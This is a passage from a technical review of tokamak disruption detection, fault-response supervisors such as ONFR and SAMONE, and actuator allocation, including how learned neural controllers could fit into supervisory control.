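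Sabbagh and colleagues report that, on thousands of past shots, the detector was 100 per cent accurate for KSTAR and for MAST-U, a British spherical tokamak, and 98.6 per cent accurate for NSTX. However, in *Vertical Displacement Event Forecasting to Enable Disruption Avoidance on KSTAR with DECAF*, Tobin, Sabbagh and colleagues found that the KSTAR detector identified a VDE only 15 milliseconds before the disruption on average, well short of the 50-millisecond goal for warning time.

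The forecaster addresses this by calculating, before the plasma starts to move, how close it is to becoming uncontrollable. It uses the balance of vertical forces from the coils, the plasma current and the currents induced in the surrounding structure. *Multi-tokamak Application of a VDE Forecasting Approach for Disruption Avoidance using DECAF* reports that forecasting more than tripled the warning time on average across three machines. Tripling KSTAR's 15 milliseconds would give about 45.

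Forecasting is also harder than detection. *Vertical instability forecasting and controllability assessment of multi-device tokamak plasmas in DECAF* reports an accuracy of only 62.6 per cent for an early version of the forecaster on MAST-U data. A later version did better on KSTAR. *Avoidance of Disruptions due to Vertical Displacement Events*, by Tobin, Sabbagh and colleagues, estimates from 400 recent shots that feedback based on this version could avoid more than 82 per cent of VDEs. That figure is a projection from recorded data and measures something different from the MAST-U accuracy, so the two figures do not show how much the forecaster improved.

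### Rotating and locked tearing modes

A rotating tearing mode is fairly easy to detect because it produces an oscillating magnetic signal. Judging whether the mode will lock is harder. DECAF's offline analysis combines 15 criteria for rotating modes, and Sabbagh, Berkery and colleagues found that the combined warning came about 180 milliseconds earlier than a standard locked-mode detector's.

The KSTAR forecaster uses the forces on the rotating plasma. Riquezes, Sabbagh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Device Rotating MHD Mode Lock and Disruption Forecaster with Real-Time Feedback*, write the balance as

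$$\frac{d(I\Omega)}{dt} = T_{aux} - \frac{k_1}{\Omega} - \frac{I\Omega}{\tau_{2D}}$$

where $\Omega$ is the rotation frequency, $I$ the moment of inertia and $T_{aux}$ the push from the neutral beams. The second term on the right is magnetic drag between the mode and the structures around the plasma, with $k_1$ setting its strength, and the last is viscous drag, with $\tau_{2D}$ as its time constant. Magnetic drag grows as the rotation slows, while viscous drag shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

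$$\Omega_{crit} = \sqrt{\frac{k_1\,\tau_{2D}}{I}}$$

Above a critical rotation frequency, a small loss of speed reduces the total drag on the mode, and the beams can restore its rotation. Below that frequency, slowing increases the drag, which slows the mode further until it locks. The forecaster therefore bases its warning on how close the measured rotation is to the critical frequency.

*High-Accuracy Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting* reports 100 per cent accurate forecasts in real-time tests on more than 50 KSTAR plasmas, about half of which disrupted. The critical warnings came 0.7 to 1.5 seconds before the disruption. But with no misses in only about 25 disruptions, the true miss rate could still be as high as 11 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The experiments also concentrated on locking modes, so they provide little evidence of how often the forecaster would raise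 false alarms in routine operation.

Riquezes and colleagues also tested the forecaster on past DIII-D shots, but the real-time results come from KSTAR. Comparing rates between machines also requires a common definition of a disruption, because changing the definition can change a detector's score even if its warnings stay the same. Zamkovska and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on one. *Statistical analysis of m/n = 2/1 locked and quasi-stationary modes* (2016) counts a DIII-D shot as a disruption if the shortest time in which the plasma loses 60 per cent of its flat-top current, divided by 0.6, is below 40 milliseconds.

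A simple locked-mode threshold remains useful alongside more elaborate methods. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) reports that a neural network that classified the plasma's state missed about 10 per cent of disruptions in test shots, but that the network and a locked-mode detector together caught almost all of them. The network's inputs apparently lacked some of the information that explains why modes lock.

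### Density limits and radiative collapse

The usual measure of the density limit is the Greenwald fraction, which compares the average electron density $n$, in units of $10^{20}$ per cubic metre, with a limit set by the plasma current $I_p$ in millions of amperes and the plasma's minor radius $a$ in metres:

$$f_{GW} = \frac{n\,\pi a^2}{I_p}$$

A Greenwald fraction near 1 means that the plasma is close to the density limit. The fraction can rise without added fuel if the plasma current falls faster than the density, so the detector also has to run during ramp-down. Blanken and colleagues propose three states for the detector (below, close to and above the limit), but did not include the detector in their first TCV implementation.

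The Greenwald limit is an empirical density limit for the whole plasma. DECAF's offline analysis also tests a local explanation, in which a magnetic island grows when it radiates more power than the electric current deposits in it. That test needs profiles of radiation, temperature and current, so it requires more diagnostics than a density reading.

Radiative collapse begins when impurities such as tungsten radiate away heat from the plasma's core. The signals to monitor are the share of heating power being radiated and the temperature profile. On KSTAR, warnings based on a collapse in electron temperature came about 0.7 seconds before disruption. However, *Electron temperature profile evolution analysis in preparation for real-time disruption prediction* lists several causes of such a collapse, including tearing modes and impurity build-up, and the right response depends on the cause. When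 Sabbagh, Bustos-Ramirez and colleagues wrote in 2025, they had only just installed a separate real-time event for radiative collapse and had not yet connected it to the heating system.

### Actuator trips and diagnostic failures

Software detects an actuator trip by comparing what the PCS requested with what the hardware delivered. Because DIII-D pulses its beams, a test of instantaneous power would give a false alarm at every planned pause. Averaging over several pulses removes these false alarms but delays detection of real trips. A status signal from the power supply avoids the delay, provided the supply reports its own faults correctly.

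Hardware events received less attention than plasma events in the TCV work. In their 2017 workshop slides, *Real-time plasma event monitoring and supervisory control on TCV*, Blanken, Felici and colleagues name gyrotron trips as a hardware failure that the PCS must handle, and sketch a fuller design that reports actuator availability and actual power. The monitor they later described in detail did not yet cover all hardware and control-system states.

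The PCS's input checks catch missing, frozen or impossible signals, but they can miss a sensor that drifts slowly within its normal range. Detecting the drift requires comparing the sensor with other sensors or with a model's prediction. The 2017 slides propose such a comparison between observed and predicted plasma profiles. Diagnostic checks become more important as event detection expands. Ramon, Erickson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification and Validation of Real-Time Diagnostics for the KSTAR Plasma Control System* that DECAF required more real-time measurements on KSTAR, which need their own test cases.

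### When a learned controller is in the loop

The controllers in these papers are conventional, and engineers tuned the detection thresholds on the plasmas that such controllers produce. A learned controller may hold the plasma in a different state, where the same threshold leaves less time to respond. Degrave and colleagues reported growth rates on TCV from 150 to 1,400 per second. If a detector declares a VDE at 1 centimetre and the limit is 5 centimetres, the PCS has 11 milliseconds left at the lower rate and about 1 millisecond at the higher. A threshold based on the estimated time to the limit would adapt to the change, but it would require a reliable growth-rate estimate.

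Untuned thresholds can also cause false alarms. A position-error threshold set for a PID loop, whose integral term removes steady error, might be exceeded throughout a safe shot if a learned policy leaves the steady offset that Tracey and colleagues describe. The VDE test would be less affected because the product of displacement and velocity would stay near zero.

Some detectors look for a difference between the plasma's state and its target. If a neural network chooses a bad target and the lower-level control loops follow it accurately, that difference stays small, so these detectors can miss the problem. To catch it, a detector has to measure how close the plasma is to the physical limit.

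Rothstein (2024), in slides on machine learning for DIII-D, considers it good at keeping plasmas stable in conditions already explored but poor at extrapolating to new ones. The 2017 TCV slides describe a similar "trusted zone", where simulations and experiments have tested the plasma control system. Engineers could base thresholds on the range of the controller's training data to detect the departures from normal operation that Subbotin and colleagues would treat as failures. They would need to check the detectors across the same range, because a controller trained on more varied plasmas could remain reliable where the detectors are not.

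Sensor faults are harder to detect when the controller and the detector share sensors. Suppose a fault makes the plasma appear 2 centimetres lower than it is. A controller that acts on this reading will move the plasma 2 centimetres too high, and the measured error will return to zero. A vertical displacement event (VDE) detector that uses the same reading will then register neither displacement nor motion, even though the plasma is closer to the wall. A PID loop would make the same mistake, but the effect of one bad sensor on the command is harder to predict when a neural network combines dozens of raw signals.

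KSTAR's VDE forecaster uses a fitted model to estimate the plasma's current profile from magnetic measurements, so a fault in those measurements could affect both the forecast and a controller that uses them. A separate set of probes would remove this common cause of failure, but running the detector as separate software does not. A temperature-based detector can catch some events without the magnetic signals.

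## Choosing the response to an off-normal event

Once the plasma control system (PCS) has declared an off-normal event, it can adjust the heating and continue the shot, switch to a less demanding plan, ramp the plasma down, or request disruption mitigation. Strait and colleagues prefer continuing the shot to stopping it early where feasible, and a controlled shutdown to a rapid one. The choice also depends on what has already happened in the shot. For example, if a density fault has switched off the microwaves and a tearing mode then locks, the PCS may not be able to use the microwaves against the mode.

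### Finite-state fault response on DIII-D and KSTAR

Engineers at General Atomics, which operates DIII-D, led the development of a fault response system that tracks this history. They call it ONFR, for off-normal and fault response, where "off-normal" refers to plasma events and "fault" to hardware failures. *Implementing a Finite-State Off-Normal and Fault Response System for Robust Tokamak Operation*, by Eidietis, Humphreys and colleagues, lists three priorities for the system. It should first protect the machine from damage. It should then avoid unnecessary mitigation, which lengthens the wait before the next shot. Finally, it should help the plasma recover so that more of the shot is useful.

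ONFR is a finite state machine, like TCV's event monitor, but its states are modes of operation. Strait and colleagues explain that each state can have its own rules for leaving it, so the same measurement can lead to different responses. For example, an engineer could have the system try to rotate the island again if a mode locks during flat-top, but trigger mitigation if a mode locks during an emergency ramp-down. A plain list of if-then rules would need extra conditions to distinguish the two cases, and it would grow quickly as engineers added events. Eidietis (2018), in *Implementing a Finite-State Off-Normal & Fault Response (ONFR) System*, gives compactness as one advantage of the approach and an always well-defined tokamak state as another.

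Eidietis, Sammuli and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing a finite-state off-normal and fault response system for robust disruption avoidance*, list four features that robust event handling needs: responding in sequence when one event leads to another, recovering from an event, handling several events at once, and deciding which response has priority for an actuator. Their most complex DIII-D test went through the following steps in a single shot, with no action by the operators:

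1. A 2/1 tearing mode appeared, and ONFR used microwaves to drive a current at the mode and suppress it.
2. The plasma became too dense for the microwaves, so ONFR switched them off to protect the machine. Microwaves that a dense plasma reflects can damage equipment.
3. The mode locked, and ONFR applied a rotating magnetic field to drag the island round.
4. ONFR used the microwaves again, timed to reach the centre of the island as it turned, and the plasma ramped down safely.

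The mode locked despite the microwaves, so the shot could not continue as planned, but ONFR still brought it to a safe end. A rule that only applied microwaves to every tearing mode would have had no other response available once the density rose. One demonstration is not enough to establish how often the sequence would work, but Strait and colleagues describe something similar as a typical use of ONFR, in which microwaves and forced rotation limit the mode's growth until the plasma can ramp down. They also report that slow forced rotation with timed microwaves has suppressed an island completely and restored H-mode, so this type of response does not always have to end the shot.

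Barr (2020), in slides for a technical meeting on ITER disruptions, sets targets for how often each type of response should be needed. Continuous control during normal operation should prevent at least 99 per cent of disruptions. Responses to specific events, such as temporarily lowering the plasma's performance, should be needed to prevent less than 0.9 per cent, and rapid controlled shutdown less than 0.09 per cent. Mitigation should be needed for less than 0.01 per cent. If continuous control prevents exactly 99 per cent, event responses and rapid shutdown must each handle nine out of ten of the cases that reach them.

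KSTAR's use of ONFR is less clear. Eidietis, Humphreys and colleagues tested multi-stage handling of locked modes on both DIII-D and KSTAR, and Eidietis's 2018 summary lists ONFR as operating on DIII-D, KSTAR and EAST, a superconducting tokamak in China. But in *Advances and Challenges in KSTAR plasma control toward long-pulse, high-performance experiments*, Hahn, Bak and colleagues (2019) still refer to an "upcoming" ONFR design for KSTAR. The software had probably run in KSTAR experiments by then but had not become the routine way to handle faults.

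KSTAR's scheme sorted faults by how well the plasma control system (PCS) could still control the plasma current. If the PCS could maintain the current despite the fault, the shot continued. If it could only ramp the current down, it carried out a soft stop, and if it had lost control of the current, a hard stop. In one example, a fault in the armour of a neutral beam started a soft stop, which included switching off the beams when the plasma current fell below 200,000 amperes so that they would not shine through to the wall. The loss of beam power then led to a minimum-current fault, which called for a hard stop. A supervisor therefore has to account for faults that its own responses can cause.

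### Local and central handling on ASDEX Upgrade

The discharge control system of ASDEX Upgrade, a tokamak in Garching, Germany, strictly separates local from central exception handling (Treutterer, Neu and colleagues, 2013, *Event detection and exception handling strategies in the ASDEX Upgrade discharge control system*). Local handling confines a problem to the smallest possible part of the control system, which keeps the central decision logic small. If one density sensor failed, for example, the density controller could switch to another without involving the heating or shape controllers.

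Central handling deals with problems that require several controllers to act together. Treutterer and colleagues explain that events affecting machine protection require more than a simple stop, even on a medium-sized tokamak. A shutdown has to coordinate the plasma current, shape, heating and fuelling.

The central state machine consists of segments of the pulse schedule, the programme that operators prepare before a shot. Each segment covers a time window and contains waveforms that set the targets and control methods. It also contains the conditions that define an exception and instructions for jumping to another segment. Operators can therefore describe a response the same way they describe the planned experiment. Treutterer and colleagues report that handling events automatically has saved experimental time and cost.

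Prepared waveforms may not fit the plasma's state when an exception occurs, because nobody can know that state exactly in advance. If a ramp-down segment starts at 1 million amperes but the current has already fallen to 800,000, the PCS would first have to raise the current to follow a fixed waveform. ASDEX Upgrade's control system can avoid this by generating a waveform from the plasma's state during the shot, as it does for its soft landing.

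A well-chosen response can prevent a disruption. In an ASDEX Upgrade experiment reproduced by Strait and colleagues, one plasma near the H-mode density limit crossed the warning boundary and disrupted, while another recovered after the gas fuelling stopped and microwaves drove current in the plasma. In all the shots they show, a warning at the proposed threshold would have come early enough to avoid the disruption. According to Sieglin, Maraschek and Gude (2023), the machine's control system can detect events and change its control goals during a shot, which is necessary for this type of recovery.

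A neural policy that combines many sensors makes sensor faults harder to handle locally, because one failed probe may change every coil command. Local software could substitute an estimate for the missing signal, but only if engineers had tested the network with such estimates. Otherwise, the supervisor would have to handle the fault centrally by replacing the whole policy.

### How SAMONE separates events from actuators

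TCV's supervisor, SAMONE (Supervisory control and Actuator Management with Off-Normal Events), chooses a response without choosing the hardware to carry it out. Vu, Felici and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control*, criticise earlier designs for linking events directly to actuators, which ties the supervisor to the details of a particular machine's heating systems. If a rule names one gyrotron, engineers must change the rule when that gyrotron is unavailable or when they move the software to another tokamak.

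Vu and colleagues also describe the finite-state work by Eidietis's group as an early stage, when a threshold could trigger only a soft shutdown or mitigation. This understates what ONFR did in the DIII-D test, where it aimed microwaves at a mode and later rotated an island. The criticism of direct links to actuators does not depend on that description and explains most of SAMONE's design.

The software has two layers. The tokamak-dependent layer uses TCV's sensors and models to estimate general quantities, such as a mode's amplitude or the available heating power. It also converts a requested heating power into a voltage and a requested heating location into mirror angles. The tokamak-agnostic layer, whose code does not depend on a particular machine, contains the event monitor, supervisor, actuator manager and controllers.

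The event monitor sends discrete states to the supervisor, which selects a control scenario, a prioritised list of control tasks such as "stabilise the 2/1 mode" followed by "hold the plasma pressure". Only the supervisor assesses how serious an event is. The actuator manager and controllers work the same way in an emergency as in normal operation, but with different tasks and targets.

Vu and colleagues say that the tokamak-agnostic layer could move directly to another machine. Operators would still have to set the thresholds, controller gains and targets for each tokamak, and often for each shot. *Integrated real-time supervisory control actuator management for handling of off-normal-events* (Vu, Sauter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team has proposed the architecture to ASDEX Upgrade and ITER, but their experimental results all come from TCV, so they do not test whether the same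 code works well elsewhere.

### From danger level to scenario

In SAMONE, a finite state machine first gives each event one of five danger levels: no, low, medium, high or extreme. A second state machine converts the danger level into a reaction level from 0 to 4. A mapping then combines the reaction levels of all active events and selects one scenario for the current control cycle.

| Reaction level | Type of scenario | Purpose | Reversible |
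|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | Continue the planned shot | Yes |
| 1 | Recovery | Correct the problem and return to the plan | Yes |
| 2 | Backup | Run an alternative set of tasks | Yes |
| 3 | Soft shutdown | End the plasma in a controlled way | No |
| 4 | Disruption mitigation | Reduce the harm from a disruption | No |

The danger level describes how far an event has developed, and the reaction level describes what the PCS should do about it. A fully developed event may still need only a mild reaction. There are five levels of each kind, which Vu and colleagues explain is a coincidence. Between shots, operators can change the thresholds for assigning either level without rewriting the supervisor.

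Levels 3 and 4 are irreversible because a plasma that has lost much of its current and heating cannot simply resume its planned programme, and mitigation ends the plasma. Irreversibility also prevents a noisy signal from making the PCS alternate between shutting down and continuing. However, one false alarm at level 3 ends the shot, so these levels need more conservative thresholds than recovery or backup.

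With one scenario of each type, SAMONE can simply select the scenario for the highest reaction level required. If one event calls for recovery and another for soft shutdown, it selects soft shutdown. Operators can also define several recovery or backup scenarios. For two events, they might prepare one recovery scenario for each event alone and another for both together, since each case may need different tasks.

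Some combinations of events are more dangerous than either event alone. Vu and colleagues give the example of a locked mode at a low danger level, which becomes much more serious if radiated power is also rising. If each event alone called for only a mild reaction, the highest-level rule would still select a mild one. SAMONE therefore defines the combination as a new "virtual" event with its own danger and reaction levels.

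This keeps the supervisor's logic simple, but engineers have to anticipate the dangerous combinations. Ten events form 45 pairs, before counting groups of three or more. A full mapping would be larger still because each event has five reaction levels, so three events alone would give 125 combinations. Most combinations will not need special treatment, and Vu and colleagues include only those they consider relevant. If engineers leave out a combination that matters, SAMONE will treat its events as unrelated.

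### Two tearing modes at once

Vu and colleagues work through an example with a 2/1 and a 4/3 tearing mode present at the same time. In a 4/3 mode, the field lines make four turns the long way for every three the short way. SAMONE sets each mode's danger level from its amplitude, but the modes have different consequences. A 2/1 mode can trigger a disruption, while the 4/3 mode in this example only lowers performance by reducing the number of neutrons from fusion reactions.

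The 2/1 mode can therefore trigger any reaction up to mitigation, while the 4/3 mode can trigger nothing beyond recovery. The table shows the paper's two situations and adds a third, in which both modes have the same danger level. The third uses the paper's reaction levels and the default highest-level rule.

| Situation | 2/1 mode | 4/3 mode | Selected scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | Medium danger, reaction 2 | No or low danger, reaction 0 | Backup |
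| Both at medium danger | Medium danger, reaction 2 | Medium danger, reaction 1 | Backup |
| Second example | Extreme danger, reaction 4 | High danger, reaction 1 | Mitigation |

Even if both modes had the same amplitude and the same operator-set danger thresholds, SAMONE would react more strongly to the 2/1 mode. A supervisor that responded to amplitude alone would react either too strongly to the 4/3 mode or too weakly to the 2/1 mode. It might end a useful shot because of a modest loss of performance, or keep running while a disruption developed.

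In the first example, the backup scenario can activate three tasks. A tearing-mode controller aims microwaves at the 2/1 island and uses all the microwave power it receives. A PID controller adjusts the heating to keep beta, a measure of plasma pressure relative to magnetic pressure, near its target. A feedforward controller supplies heating that the operators programmed before the shot. SAMONE's actuator manager divides the heating capacity among the three.

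In the second example, the 4/3 mode still requires only recovery, but the 2/1 mode requires mitigation. The mapping gives mitigation priority because restoring performance is pointless when a disruption is imminent. The controllers take no part in this decision, and each would continue its own task until the supervisor changed the list.

### TCV shot 65566

Vu and colleagues tested SAMONE on TCV in shots that approached the H-mode density limit. In shot 65566, a rising gas flow pushed the plasma towards the limit while the PCS calculated how close it was. The calculation used the plasma's edge density, scaled for comparison with the limit, and $H_{98y2}$, the ratio of the plasma's energy confinement time to the time an empirical formula predicts.

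The two quantities place the plasma at a point on a graph, where an empirical curve marks the disruption limit. SAMONE set the danger level using the distance $d$ from the point to the curve, which was positive on the safe side and negative once the plasma had crossed the limit.

| Distance to the limit | Danger and scenario | Neutral-beam heating | Gas flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the first threshold | None, normal | Constant at 0.65 MW | Constant, then rising quickly |
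| Between the first threshold and the limit | Low, normal | Rising from 0.65 MW towards 1.3 MW as $d$ falls | Rising more slowly |
| Past the limit, before the last threshold | Medium, recovery | Maximum, 1.3 MW | Frozen at its current rate |
| Past the last threshold | High, soft shutdown | Reduced to zero | Reduced to zero |

The shot went through the first three rows. As the plasma approached the limit, SAMONE activated extra tasks that increased the heating and slowed the rise in gas flow. It stayed in the normal scenario because low danger did not require a different one. When the plasma reached the limit, SAMONE switched to recovery, requested the maximum heating and froze the gas flow. The plasma disrupted before it reached the soft-shutdown threshold.

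The supervisor also monitored how much energy the neutral beam had delivered. It would have started a soft shutdown at 95 per cent of the beam's 1.3-megajoule limit, but the shot never reached that level. In a longer shot, the two events could have interacted, because raising the heating to protect against the density limit would make the beam reach its energy threshold sooner. The beam would take 1.9 seconds to reach the threshold at 0.65 megawatts, but only 0.95 seconds at 1.3 megawatts.

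Vu and colleagues wanted the plasma to approach the limit slowly so that they could study it, and the disruption therefore does not by itself mean that SAMONE failed. They put the medium-danger threshold exactly on the empirical disruption limit, whereas a protective setup would normally act sooner. They write that they deliberately set the soft-shutdown threshold quite far from the limit so that the plasma would disrupt, but also that they had not yet determined this threshold well.

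In an earlier preprint, Vu and colleagues wrote that the plasma "unfortunately" disrupted before the soft shutdown began, and did not say that they had wanted a disruption. Both versions state that the experiment aimed to approach the density limit slowly, so that aim is well supported. The claim that the team also intended the disruption rests only on the later version.

The shot shows that SAMONE could calculate a danger level during a real plasma, switch scenarios and change the heating and gas in the planned order. It did not test soft shutdown or mitigation, since neither scenario ran. It is also weak evidence about recovery, which started only when the plasma had reached the limit. Freezing the gas flow kept gas entering at a constant rate, whereas fuelling stopped completely in the ASDEX Upgrade shot that recovered. The machines differ, so the comparison does not show that stopping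 the gas would have saved the TCV plasma.

To measure how well the supervisor prevents disruptions, the team would need to start recovery earlier and compare similar shots with and without the recovery. Strait and colleagues describe a TCV experiment that made such a comparison. Injected neon caused a large tearing mode at 1.5 seconds. In two shots, soft X-ray and locked-mode signals triggered microwaves aimed at the mode, and the plasma regained its energy from before the injection. A third shot, without the response, was the reference. The experiment tested only one prepared response to one chain of events, but it gives more direct evidence of benefit than shot 65566.

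### Where a learned controller would fit

In SAMONE, a learned controller would serve a task like any other controller. The supervisor would activate the task, and the actuator manager would set which resources the network could use. The network would issue its commands and request resources for the next cycle. It could not take a gyrotron from another task or decide that the shot should continue. Vu and colleagues report no shot with a neural policy under SAMONE. Shot 65566 used feedforward and disruption-avoidance controllers, and their paper predates the TCV neural-policy results that Degrave and colleagues published in 2022.

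A network that sets heating power would fit this arrangement fairly easily. It could replace the PID controller that regulates beta, using the same measurements and target. But the power available to it might change suddenly when the supervisor activated a tearing-mode task. If the network had trained with the full 1.3 megawatts always available, a reduction to 0.65 megawatts would fall outside its training conditions. Training would need to include such changes, and the network would need the current power limit as an input.

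A policy that commands all the coils would be harder to include in SAMONE. The TCV policy of Degrave and colleagues sets all its coil voltages together, and each command depends on the other coils responding. If the actuator manager withdrew one coil, the remaining commands might no longer suit the plasma. SAMONE could assign the whole coil set to one task, but it would then have few actuators left to allocate among other tasks. A coil fault would require either a policy trained to work without that coil or a change to another controller.

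*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes a different way to combine learned controllers, in which controllers cannot communicate with one another and engineers must package any that need to interact as a single controller. No controller has to wait for another's result, so future versions of the framework can run the controllers in parallel. The paper suggests that later applications could turn individual controllers on or off in different parts of a shot. SAMONE makes this kind of change when it selects a scenario, which it can do at a planned time or in response to an event.

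SAMONE's plasma events would apply to a learned controller without modification, so a network that drove the plasma towards the density limit could trigger the same recovery scenario. This protection works only if the recovery scenario stops the faulty network from controlling the task, so the operators would need to list a task that uses a classical controller, or assign the network's actuators to a different task with higher priority.

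Engineers could also add events that describe the network itself, such as inputs outside its training range or commands that stay at their limits. A brief event might need no reaction, while a longer one could trigger a backup scenario with a classical controller. If SAMONE returned to normal as soon as the inputs were back in range, the network might push the plasma out again and cause repeated switching. A required waiting period would reduce this risk. If the network has already failed once, it may be safer to keep the classical controller for the rest of the shot, even though the switch to backup is normally reversible.

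## Dividing heating and other actuators among controllers

A supervisor such as SAMONE decides which control tasks run and sets their priorities, but the tasks may still need the same hardware. ITER's microwave system will have 24 gyrotrons and 11 steerable mirrors. *Actuator allocation for integrated control in tokamaks* (Maljaars and Felici, 2017) lists at least four tasks that need this system during flat-top alone: suppressing tearing modes, controlling the plasma's profiles, removing impurities, and controlling sawteeth, which are periodic collapses of the core temperature. Operators of present machines usually reserve each actuator for one task for a whole experiment. ITER will have too few actuators for that, so its plasma control system (PCS) needs an actuator manager to divide them among tasks during the shot.

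### Why controllers do not choose their own actuators

Suppose a pressure controller and a tearing-mode controller can both command the same gyrotron. The pressure controller aims the beam at the plasma's centre, while the tearing-mode controller has to aim it at the mode's magnetic island, which in one TCV shot was a little over halfway to the edge. If both commanded the steering mirror, it could move back and forth and accomplish neither task.

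Controllers with separate gyrotrons can also work against each other. Blanken and colleagues point out that suppressing a tearing mode may require a temporary drop in plasma pressure. A pressure controller acting alone would respond to the drop by adding heat. They therefore prefer a central supervisor to letting each controller decide separately.

An earlier system on ASDEX Upgrade left most decisions about tearing-mode tasks to the tearing-mode controller. Vu, Blanken and colleagues (2018), in *Tokamak-agnostic actuator management for multi-task integrated control*, call the system an excellent first demonstration but argue that a plasma control system with many kinds of task should separate the supervisor, actuator manager and controllers.

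Allocating actuators among controllers does not remove every conflict, because heating changes both the pressure and the current profile. Engineers can combine closely linked tasks in one controller, separate them by location or timescale, or have the supervisor run only the more important one. Maljaars and Felici assume that engineers have already dealt with these links before the actuator manager allocates the actuators.

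### How the TCV scheme allocates actuators

In the scheme of Vu and colleagues, each task requests a range of three quantities: amount, position and type. A tearing-mode task might request 0.5 to 1 megawatt of microwaves, aimed at the island, that drive current in the same direction as the plasma current. The request does not name a gyrotron. One control cycle works as follows:

1. The supervisor activates tasks and gives each a different priority between 0 and 1.
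2. The actuator manager compares the requests from the previous cycle with the power, position and availability of each actuator. It assigns each actuator to at most one task.
3. Each controller receives the combined range of its assigned actuators and computes a command within that range. It also sends a request for the next cycle, which can exceed the present allocation.
4. The actuator manager checks the commands against the allocation and the hardware limits, then converts them into commands for individual actuators.

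An allocation fully satisfies a request if it reaches the maximum of the requested range, and partly satisfies it if it reaches only the minimum. If the manager cannot meet a task's minimum, it allocates nothing to that task, which leaves the hardware free for others. Operators can also exclude an actuator from a task or mark it as preferred.

Several allocations may meet these conditions, so the manager chooses the one with the lowest cost. Vu and colleagues describe the cost function in words. It accounts for task priorities and penalises activating an actuator, switching it to another task and moving it to a new position. It also favours satisfying as many tasks as possible with as few actuators as possible.

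Maljaars and Felici give an explicit version of the optimisation for heating systems:

$$\min_z\; z^T H z + f^T z \quad \text{subject to} \quad A z \le b,\quad z_{min} \le z \le z_{max}$$

The vector $z$ contains the power sent along each connection between a source, a launcher and a target in the plasma. It also contains variables that equal 1 for an active connection and 0 otherwise. The matrix $H$ and vector $f$ define the objective function. The inequalities exclude impossible allocations, such as one gyrotron feeding two launchers at once, and the bounds limit each variable.

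Two of the terms in the cost are

$$J_P = \frac{\nu_P}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} W_t\left(\frac{P_t^{alloc}-P_t^{req}}{P_t^{norm}}\right)^2$$

$$J_{\Delta\rho} = \frac{\nu_{\Delta\rho}}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{d,t}\,(\rho_t^{req}-\rho_d)^2$$

The power term $J_P$ penalises the difference between allocated and requested power at each of $T$ targets. The weight $W_t$ includes the task's priority, and $P_t^{norm}$ scales the error. The position term $J_{\Delta\rho}$ favours those of the $D$ launchers that already point near the target. Here $\rho_d$ is where launcher $d$ points now, and $\alpha_{d,t}$ is 1 if the launcher serves target $t$. Users weight the terms with the factors $\nu$. Other terms penalise errors in the driven current and the beam's width, changes in source power, and new connections between sources and launchers.

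The number of possible allocations grows quickly with the hardware. With four gyrotrons and five targets, ASDEX Upgrade's manager had 1,296 options and could evaluate them all in less than 0.3 milliseconds. Maljaars and Felici calculate about $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ options for ITER's microwave system with five targets, although some would be physically impossible. Checking them all at the ASDEX Upgrade speed would take about a thousand years. Their method can find a good allocation without checking every option. The TCV manager checks every allocation that satisfies the requests, which is practical with only a few launchers.

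### Three sources and two tasks

In a simple example, three 0.5-megawatt gyrotrons, each with its own launcher, can serve either a tearing-mode task or a pressure task. Each task requests 1 megawatt, so the sources are 0.5 megawatts short. If the manager strictly prioritized the tearing-mode task, that task would receive two gyrotrons and the pressure task one. If one gyrotron then tripped, the tearing-mode task would have both remaining gyrotrons and the pressure task none.

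A cost function can give a different result. Suppose the tearing-mode task has a weight of 1 and the pressure task a weight of 0.6, matching the priorities Blanken and colleagues used in one TCV shot. With powers in megawatts, and without the constant factors that do not affect the ranking, the power term becomes

$$J = (P_{TM}-1)^2 + 0.6\,(P_\beta-1)^2$$

where $P_{TM}$ is the power for the tearing-mode task and $P_\beta$ the power for the pressure task.

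| Working gyrotrons | Tearing-mode task | Pressure task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 MW | 0.5 MW | 0.15 |
| Three | 0.5 MW | 1 MW | 0.25 |
| Two | 1 MW | None | 0.60 |
| Two | 0.5 MW | 0.5 MW | 0.40 |
| Two | None | 1 MW | 1.00 |

With three gyrotrons, the allocation that minimizes the objective is the same as under strict priority. But after the trip, the minimizing allocation gives one gyrotron to each task, because squaring the errors penalizes one large shortfall more than two moderate ones. Under this term alone, both gyrotrons would go to the tearing-mode task only if the pressure task's weight were below one-third.

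An even split could leave too little power to suppress the mode. *Control of NTMs and integrated multi-actuator plasma control on TCV* (Kong, Blanken and colleagues, 2019) reports a shot in which even 0.75 megawatts aimed at a 2/1 mode did not fully stabilise it. The requested ranges in the TCV scheme can prevent this split. If the tearing-mode task sets its minimum at 1 megawatt, the manager cannot give it only one gyrotron. With the weights above, the manager would give the task both.

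The effect of the trip also depends on which gyrotron fails. If it was serving the pressure task, the other two can stay where they are. If it was serving the tearing-mode task, the manager has to reassign the pressure task's gyrotron and re-aim its beam. Re-aiming would take about 100 milliseconds at the mirror speed reported for DIII-D.

Allocating some power before a mode appears may reduce this competition. In a comparable TCV shot, Kong and colleagues switched on the control beam early and gradually lowered its power. No 2/1 mode appeared until they turned the beam off at 0.36 megawatts. These two shots suggest that prevention needs less power than suppression, but the beam may have to stay on much longer and use more total energy.

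### Pressure, safety factor and tearing modes on TCV

Kong and colleagues also tested control of tearing modes, pressure and the safety factor in one TCV shot. The safety factor is the number of turns a field line makes the long way round the ring for each turn the short way, and its profile depends on how current is distributed in the plasma. The team reserved a 0.75-megawatt launcher for pressure and safety-factor control, and two 0.5-megawatt launchers could serve any of the three tasks.

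When a 2/1 mode appeared, the supervisor gave tearing-mode control the highest priority, and the manager assigned it one of the two shared launchers. The control system reduced the beam's power while the mirror moved, to limit disturbance to the other tasks. The mode disappeared completely when the beam reached it. The safety-factor result is less certain because the controller followed a model's estimate, as TCV had no internal measurement of the current profile.

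Blanken and colleagues ran the same three tasks in shot 57813 with less success. The control system first used limited power from one launcher to try to prevent a 2/1 mode, but the mode appeared at 1.3 seconds. The manager then made the launcher's full power available to suppress it, and at 1.8 seconds added a second launcher, which had been heating the plasma's centre. The supervisor and manager followed their rules, but the power they provided did not stabilise the plasma, and the mode lasted until the end of the shot.

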